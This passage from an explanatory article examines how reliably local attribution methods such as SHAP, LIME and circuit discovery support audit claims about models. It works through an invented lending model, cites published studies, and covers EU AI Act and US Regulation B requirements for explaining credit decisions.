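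Later studies are more encouraging. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) presents a modified search method whose circuits were at least as stable under resampling. It also reports that differently worded templates activate distinct circuits, so mixing templates may cause some of the instability. In *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the circuits found before and after rewording one task's instructions had a Jaccard index of 0.75, compared with 0.65 to 0.70 for circuits from two halves of the same data, so rewording changed the circuits no more than sampling did.

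*How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found that graphs of single prompts share a common core. Across 100 prompts, the features that best predicted a concept appeared 6 to 21 times as often as a random feature, while the outer parts of the graphs varied. Birardi and Paulo report average overlaps of only 0.29 to 0.47 between sets of features from different phrasings. However, they made 1,225 comparisons for US states, the number of possible pairs among 50 states, so the state probably changed along with the wording.

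Paraphrasing can also affect attributions to the prompt. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (2026) tests a method that locates the parts of a conversation responsible for an unsafe reply. After the user's messages were paraphrased, the method's accuracy score for finding the right message fell from 61.9 to 46.9 out of 100, while its score for finding the right words fell only from 91.4 to 88.0.

The effect of a random seed depends on what the seed controls:

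- **The altered prompts.** *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) repeated an analysis with 64 altered prompts ten times. The attributions barely changed for GPT-3.5 but varied more for Llama 3.1 and Claude 2.1. The test used a single question, "What is the meaning of life?"
- **The explainer's training.** *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) trained an attribution method with three seeds. Its performance was usually stable, but on one task the seed used for the main results scored 2.99, while the average was 2.50.
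- **The language model's training.** Caraker and colleagues fine-tuned DistilBERT, a small language model, with five seeds and found that the order of importance was unstable for 14.5% of word pairs. When they added random noise to the model's attention weights instead, 88% of adjacent pairs were unstable, so artificial noise can greatly exaggerate the effect of retraining.

Researchers have studied the keep rate less. Cohen-Wang and colleagues varied the number of copies from 32 to 256 but always kept each source with probability 0.5. The closest evidence comes from Méloux and colleagues, who added random noise to GPT-2's input and found that different amounts of noise led to different circuits.

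### Neighbourhoods without a distance

The advice to report attributions over a range of bandwidths applies directly to the keep rate. For the chatbot, the auditor could report each passage's coefficient at p = 0.5 and p = 0.9, the effect of removing that passage alone, and the effect of removing every passage that states the fee. The argument for a null model also applies, and the random features that Birardi and Paulo used as a control serve much the same purpose.

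The idea of a neighbourhood needs more adjustment, because text has no natural measure of distance. Deleting the word "not", a tiny edit, can reverse the meaning of a contract. In *The Illusion of Robustness* (2026), even adding irrelevant text (made-up words or random web pages) to questions changed some of GPT-5.4's individual answers. The auditor can instead define the neighbourhood as a list of realistic changes, such as a document that the search software might have missed, an out-of-date fee or a reworded question.

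The check for collinearity also has to change, because condition numbers describe the pattern of ones and zeros, which the auditor controls, and don't measure overlap in the text. The auditor should compare the effect of removing two passages together with the sum of their separate effects. The joint effect is 1 whether either passage is enough or the model needs both, but the separate effects add up to 0 in the first case and 2 in the second. A context of 98 sentences has 4,753 pairs, so it is more practical to group sentences that state the same fact and remove each group together.

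Spatial methods that rely on nearby places being alike do not transfer to language models. Without a map, there is no obvious equivalent of spatially correlated errors or of the correction for overlapping windows. Cross-validation and AICc are no more useful for choosing the keep rate than for choosing LIME's width, because the probability of a fixed response contains no noise. If two passages state the same fee, the auditor does not need a larger sample, because deleting both passages shows directly whether the answer depends on them.

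## Which audit claims local attributions can support

An auditor can test directly whether a chatbot's answer depends on two passages by deleting them. Most claims about a credit model can also be tested directly. Attributions can suggest which test to run, but inferring a claim from an attribution without testing it requires further assumptions, some of which often fail.

| Claim | What must hold besides the attribution | What most often fails | A better test |
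|---|---|---|---|
| This feature drove this decision | The reference set suits the question, and a large share of the score gap means the feature could have changed the decision | A large share may be too little to change the decision, and a small share may be enough | Change the feature, rerun the model and see whether the decision changes |
| The model relies on this feature | The credit does not come from a correlated feature, sampling error or the explainer itself | Some explainers highlight features that the model ignores | Change only this feature in realistic cases |
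| The model does not rely on this feature | An attribution near zero means no effect, in every kind of case | Effects cancel out, or appear only together with another feature | Vary the feature over its whole range, alone and together with features that carry the same information |
| The model treats two groups by different rules | The groups have similar inputs and share a reference set | The groups have different inputs | Change the group, or a suspected proxy, and nothing else |
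| This feature matters most | The attribution measures the kind of importance in question, and the order holds beyond these cases and this model | "Importance" has several meanings | Compare the effects of stated changes, and retrain if the claim goes beyond this model |

### An invented lending model

Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant 50 points for each doubling of income above £20,000. For every percentage point by which the applicant's debt ratio exceeds 20%, it deducts 2 points in the north of the city and 3 in the south. The lender approves everyone who scores zero or more.

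There are 10,000 applicants. A quarter earn £20,000, half earn £40,000 and a quarter earn £80,000. Half have a debt ratio of 20% and the other half 40%. Income, debt and postcode are unrelated. The applicants belong to two groups of 5,000, A and B, but group membership is not an input to the model. In group A, 80% live in the north, and in group B, 80% live in the south.

One refused applicant lives in the south, earns £40,000 and has a debt ratio of 40%, which gives a score of 50 − 60 = −10. The average score is 25. With independent replacement and all applicants as the reference set, the SHAP values add up to −10 − 25 = −35.

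| Feature | SHAP value | Change that would bring approval |
|---|---|---|
| Debt ratio | −27.5 | From 40% to 36.6% |
| Postcode | −7.5 | From south to north |
| Income | 0 | From £40,000 to £46,000 |

### Claims about one decision

The applicant's income has a SHAP value of zero because it scores exactly the average number of points. But the applicant would have been approved with another £6,000 a year, so concluding from the zero that income played no part would lead to bad advice.

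The attribution also does not depend on the applicant's distance to the threshold. A southern applicant with the same debts who earns £20,000 gets the same −7.5 for postcode. Scoring this applicant by the northern rule would raise the total from −60 to −40, which is still a refusal.

Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, measured how much this matters on Adult, a data set of US census records in which an income above $50,000 stood in for a successful job application. Barach changed each person's sex, race and age group to those of the more successful groups, reran the model, and called the decision biased if it changed. Barach then tested how well different measures ranked the biased decisions above the others, on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. Ranking by the size of the change in the model's score achieved 0.963.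 Ranking by the protected features' share of the total attribution achieved 0.265, which is worse than guessing, because decisions with a high share were less likely to change.

The comparison favours the direct test because Barach defined bias as a changed decision. But that is the right definition for someone who wants to know whether these features changed the decision, and checking it takes only two runs of the model. The test catches only the features that the auditor thinks to change. When Barach corrected the flagged decisions, the groups' selection rates became closer but stayed unequal, partly because features counted as merit were correlated with the protected ones.

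### Claims that a model uses or ignores a feature

With independent replacement, the exact SHAP value is zero for any feature the model does not use. A nonzero value therefore proves that the model uses the feature, though perhaps only for combinations of inputs that cannot occur. This is one of the few audit claims that an attribution can establish with almost no other evidence.

Other methods offer no such guarantee. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained image classifiers on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They planted an irrelevant cue, such as a hospital tag, in the images of one class in some training sets. They then compared four gradient-based attribution methods on images containing the tag, using a similarity index that is close to 1 when the attribution highlights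 only the tag. The table gives the range across the four methods.

| Images | Model relies on the tag | Model ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays | 0.65–0.81 | 0.46–0.61 |
| Knee X-rays | 0.47–0.76 | 0.41–0.63 |
| Dog breeds | 0.71–0.88 | 0.73–0.81 |

The attributions highlighted the tag both when the model relied on it and when it did not, and for dog breeds the two cases looked nearly the same. Adebayo and colleagues tested directly which models relied on the tag by adding it to images of other classes and counting how often the model switched to the tag's class. They required a rate above 85% for a model that relied on the tag and below 10% for one that did not.

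The attributions were even less useful when the auditor did not know what to look for. Even someone who knew about a blurred background found it hard to spot in them. If none of the inspected images contains the tag, no attribution can highlight it. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods cannot reliably reveal an unknown cue. Their evidence for this is weaker, because on clean images three of the four methods gave rather different attributions for the two kinds of model. But an auditor with only one model cannot make this comparison. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues in response that some explanations may be able to detect unknown cues.

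The claim that a model does not rely on a feature is harder to support, because a feature with a small attribution can still have a large effect. Delaunay (2026), in *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?*, describes one way this happens. When two cues both support an answer, removing one might lower the log-odds from 4.5 to 2.8 while the probability only falls from 0.989 to 0.943. Delaunay planted rules of this kind in data for language models that return probabilities instead of text. Explaining log-odds instead of probabilities made Kernel SHAP better at finding cues that could each decide the answer alone but worse at finding cues that worked only in combination, so an auditor who doesn't know the rule can't know which scale to use.

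Bilodeau and colleagues prove that SHAP cannot be guaranteed to beat guessing about a feature's effect, and they also show that errors are common in very simple models. An example is the model f(x) = ax² − x, where a is drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, with a reference set that has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.75, the SHAP value is 0.25a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1. These have opposite signs whenever a is between 0.5 and 4, which happens 31% of the time.

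For each of eight real data sets, including one on credit approval, they then trained ten neural networks and picked 20 cases. They changed one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and recorded whether raising it raised the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing on both questions in almost every experiment. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the five tabular data sets, but no method did well on the three image data sets. The test suited methods that measure local slopes, because the changes were small.

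Directly testing whether a feature affects the output can take only a few model runs. Suppose the output never changes faster than the feature does, with both measured as fractions of their ranges. If raising the feature by up to 5% can change the output by 1% or more, running the model at five evenly spaced values is certain to show some change. The number of runs needed rises quickly when features can act together. For ten features, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs at random values give a better than 90% chance of detecting a change. That many runs is feasible for a credit model but takes a lot of computation for a large language model.

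### Claims about two groups

In the lending example, the average SHAP value for debt is zero in both groups, even though most of group B faces a steeper deduction. High debts get larger negative values in the south, but low debts get larger positive ones, and the two cancel. An auditor who compared these averages would miss the steeper deduction. The opposite happened in the earlier example, where the model scored everyone by the logarithm of income but the average slopes differed between groups.

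*Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* trains a second classifier to detect differences between groups in the whole distribution of attributions, not just the average. In its experiments, this method detected proxy discrimination that comparing approval rates had missed. It would probably detect the lending model's rule too, because the attributions for debt are ±22.5 in the north and ±27.5 in the south. But it could also respond to the logarithm of income, so a positive result needs a null-model check or a direct test before anyone calls it unequal treatment.

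Attributions may also be less reliable for one group than for another. The survey *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reports that LIME's results vary more for minority groups when the data contain few similar people. It also covers deliberate manipulation, in which a model's owner shapes attributions to hide discrimination.

For the lending model, the direct test is to change an applicant's postcode and keep everything else the same. This does not change the score of an applicant with a 20% debt ratio, but it changes the score of one with a 40% ratio by 20 points. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) is more systematic. It queries the model about members of different groups and estimates how the disparity between them varies with a feature such as age or monthly income.

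### Claims about what matters most

In the lending model, income and debt each have an average absolute SHAP value of 25 points, and postcode has 5. The ranking depends on which applicants are in the sample. Income ranks first among northern applicants, with 25 points to debt's 22.5, but debt ranks first among southern applicants, with 27.5 points to income's 25.

When lenders or regulators ask what matters most, they are often considering a change, which can make the answer quite different. The model currently refuses 25% of applicants.

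| Change | Refusals afterwards |
|---|---|
| Double everyone's income | 6.25% |
| Cut debt ratios of 40% to 30% | 12.5% |
| Apply the northern rule to everyone | 12.5% |

Removing the southern rule would prevent as many refusals as the cut in debt ratios would, although the average attribution for postcode is a fifth of that for debt.

Retraining a model can reverse the order of correlated features, so an audit that makes claims beyond the deployed model can rank groups of correlated features instead of single ones. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that standard attributions can fail even for simple functions with one group of correlated features, and that attributions to whole groups can avoid this failure.

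### The case for attributions

Despite these weaknesses, attributions are still useful for deciding what to test. Trying five values of each of 20 features, one feature at a time, takes 100 model runs per applicant. Trying every combination of values for every pair of features takes 4,750. Methods such as gradients and TreeSHAP score all the features at once with much less computation. Attributions can also reveal cues an auditor might not have thought to test, as when LIME was used to find that a newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting".

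*Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (2026) uses attributions in this way to audit a model that reads clinical notes and predicts whether a patient will go home the next day. The auditors compute SHAP values for the words in the training notes and look for influential words that reveal the answer, such as "tomorrow" in "Likely home tomorrow". They mask those words and retrain the model. They mask a word only if it has a high attribution and is on a list of discharge-related terms, so the method finds only the kind of cue that its designers expected. This fits what Adebayo and colleagues found, that attributions work best for a visible cue that the auditor already suspects.

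Evidence is mixed on whether attributions help the people who read them. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier. About half of them had trained a model before. For a classifier that relied on a planted cue, the median answer was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad attributions. The attributions made people more cautious, but not enough to reject the model, and telling them about possible cues did not change the median. In a small study of hate speech detection, *Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025) found that some methods, including attention and occlusion, helped people recognise biased predictions.

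*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger experiment, with 3,735 case reviews from 37 people, including professional fraud analysts, who saw one of eight versions of SHAP or no explanation. No version reliably improved accuracy, although the estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest gain. Several versions made the reviewers more confident, and conditional replacement raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58%. An auditor who feels surer after reading attributions should probably allow for the same effect, although these reviewers were judging cases rather than auditing a model.

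### From the GWR route map to an audit sequence

*A Route Map for Successful Applications of Geographically Weighted Regression* (Comber, Brunsdon and colleagues, 2021) recommends trying an ordinary regression and MGWR before choosing a model, and an audit could follow a similar order.

The preprint of the route map gives rules of thumb for choosing a model. If every MGWR bandwidth exceeds about 80% of the maximum, an ordinary regression is probably enough. If only the local constant varies, Comber and colleagues prefer constant slopes with spatially correlated errors. If some slopes are constant and the others vary at a similar scale, the analyst can try a mixed GWR, which allows both kinds of slope. A GWR bandwidth below about 2% of the observations suggests overfitting, and the analyst should stop. The secondary checks come afterwards, first for collinearity, then outliers, then dependent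 errors.

The route map does not require analysts to choose the model with the lowest AICc. In one version of the soil analysis, the AICc was 1,106.8 for MGWR, 1,148.4 for a regression with correlated errors and 1,223.1 for ordinary regression. Comber and colleagues still chose ordinary regression, because only the intercept varied by location and the more complicated models hardly changed how they interpreted the slopes. They illustrated the route map with a single soil data set and left a simulation test to others.

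The sequence below adapts the route map to a trained model. It is not an established audit standard, and it should be tested on models with planted faults before a regulator relies on it.

| Route map | Adapted audit step | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the aims call for a local analysis | Write down the claim, the model version, the reference set and the smallest effect that matters | The lender's documentation |
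| Fit an ordinary regression | Compare outcomes between groups, and fit one simple rule to all the scores | Past inputs, scores and decisions, and group membership |
| Fit MGWR | Compute attributions and slopes over a range of widths, separately for each feature | Many runs of the model |
| Choose the simplest adequate model | Keep the simplest rule that reproduces the scores | Results of the earlier steps |
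| Check collinearity, outliers and errors | Check for overlapping features, unusual cases and sampling error, then test the claim by changing inputs | More runs of the model |
| No counterpart | Retrain, if the claim concerns the lender's data or training process | Training data, code and computing power |

Suppose a regulator suspects the lending model applies a harsher rule to group B, and decides a difference of 10 points would matter. The lender approves 82.5% of group A and 67.5% of group B. The ratio of these rates is 0.82, just above the four-fifths level that US employment regulators use as a warning sign. An auditor who checked only that ratio might have stopped here.

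The auditor next fits one rule to all 10,000 scores, with a fixed effect for each doubling of income, each point of debt and each postcode area. This rule explains 98.7% of the variation, but it is off by 5 points for every applicant and would refuse 625 low-income southerners whom the model approves. In a GWR study, an R squared above 0.8 and errors without a spatial pattern would be good reasons to keep the ordinary regression. But the lender's model is deterministic, so these errors come from its rule rather than from noise.

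In the local step, the auditor raises debt ratios by 1, 5 and 10 percentage points. The score falls by 2 points per percentage point in the north and 3 in the south, whatever the size of the change. Each doubling of income adds 50 points everywhere. Income is therefore like a variable with a very large bandwidth in MGWR, while debt has two slopes. The simple rule reproduces every score exactly once it has separate debt slopes for north and south. The auditor can report that rule instead of 10,000 sets of attributions.

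Income, debt and postcode are unrelated in this population, so the check for overlapping features finds none. If the model also used the applicant's bank branch, the auditor would have to change postcode and branch together to avoid creating impossible applicants.

For the final test, the auditor reruns the model with every applicant's region set to north. Approval rises to 87.5% in both groups, and the newly approved applicants include 1,000 members of group B and 250 of group A. The auditor can report that the model doesn't use group membership, that it deducts more for debt in the south, and that this larger deduction accounts for the whole gap in approval rates. The auditor would need repayment data to tell whether southern borrowers with high debts default more often.

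### When the auditor has less access

Outside auditors who cannot run a model may instead collect its decisions, train a stand-in model to imitate them and explain the stand-in. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) repeated an audit of Amazon's product recommendations by the news organisation The Markup and found that SHAP ranked the features differently depending on the stand-in. Even two random forests with different settings gave contradictory explanations. Such auditors can compare outcomes, but attributions from a single stand-in support only a guess about the real model.

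Auditors who can run the model need to run it as the owner does. Delaunay found that some of the language models changed their answers when one request contained several questions, so an auditor who bundled questions to save time could be testing behaviour that no applicant encounters.

Retraining is the hardest kind of access to get. Outsiders rarely have a company's data and code, and training even a second copy of one of the largest models is impractical. Caraker and colleagues prove a lower bound on the number of retrained models needed to detect a difference between two features' attributions, assuming the differences are normally distributed across retrained models. If the average difference is a tenth of its standard deviation, no procedure can reliably detect it with fewer than 13 retrained models. Their quick screen needs only one tree-based model. On the breast tumour data, 94%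 of the feature pairs it flagged were unstable, but it cannot be used to establish that a ranking is stable. Without retraining, the auditor should limit the claim to the deployed model.

### What the law asks lenders to explain

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets people ask for an explanation when a decision based on certain high-risk systems, including credit scoring, significantly harms them. The organisation that used the system must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 13 requires the system's provider to give that organisation the information it needs to interpret the output. Neither article prescribes SHAP or any other attribution method. The Act set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most high-risk duties, but the European Commission proposed postponing them in November 2025, so companies need to check which date applies to Article 13.

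Caraker and colleagues interpret Article 13 as requiring providers to disclose that SHAP audits for proxies are unreliable when features are correlated.

In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give refused applicants the specific principal reasons for the refusal. This duty is separate from the disparate-impact theory that the April 2026 rule removed. The official commentary accepts more than one way of choosing the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants, or with the average for those who only just passed. SHAP can use either group as its reference set.

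Refusal notices are one of the better uses of attributions, because they identify which factors put the applicant below a stated average. The commentary also requires the reasons to describe factors the lender actually scored, which is an argument for independent replacement.

Retraining can change the reasons, however. In an example from Caraker and colleagues, a notice might cite either income or the debt-to-income ratio, which have a correlation of about 0.85. In their simulations, the reason changed between models for 20% of refusals at a correlation of 0.3, for none between 0.5 and 0.7, and for 28% at 0.9. They suggest citing the two features jointly. But if the deployed model uses only the debt-to-income ratio, the lender should cite only that ratio.

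A notice of principal reasons also does not have to tell applicants how to get approved. The refused southerner's notice would list debt and perhaps postcode, but not income. The applicant would learn that another £6,000 a year would have been enough only if the lender reran the model.
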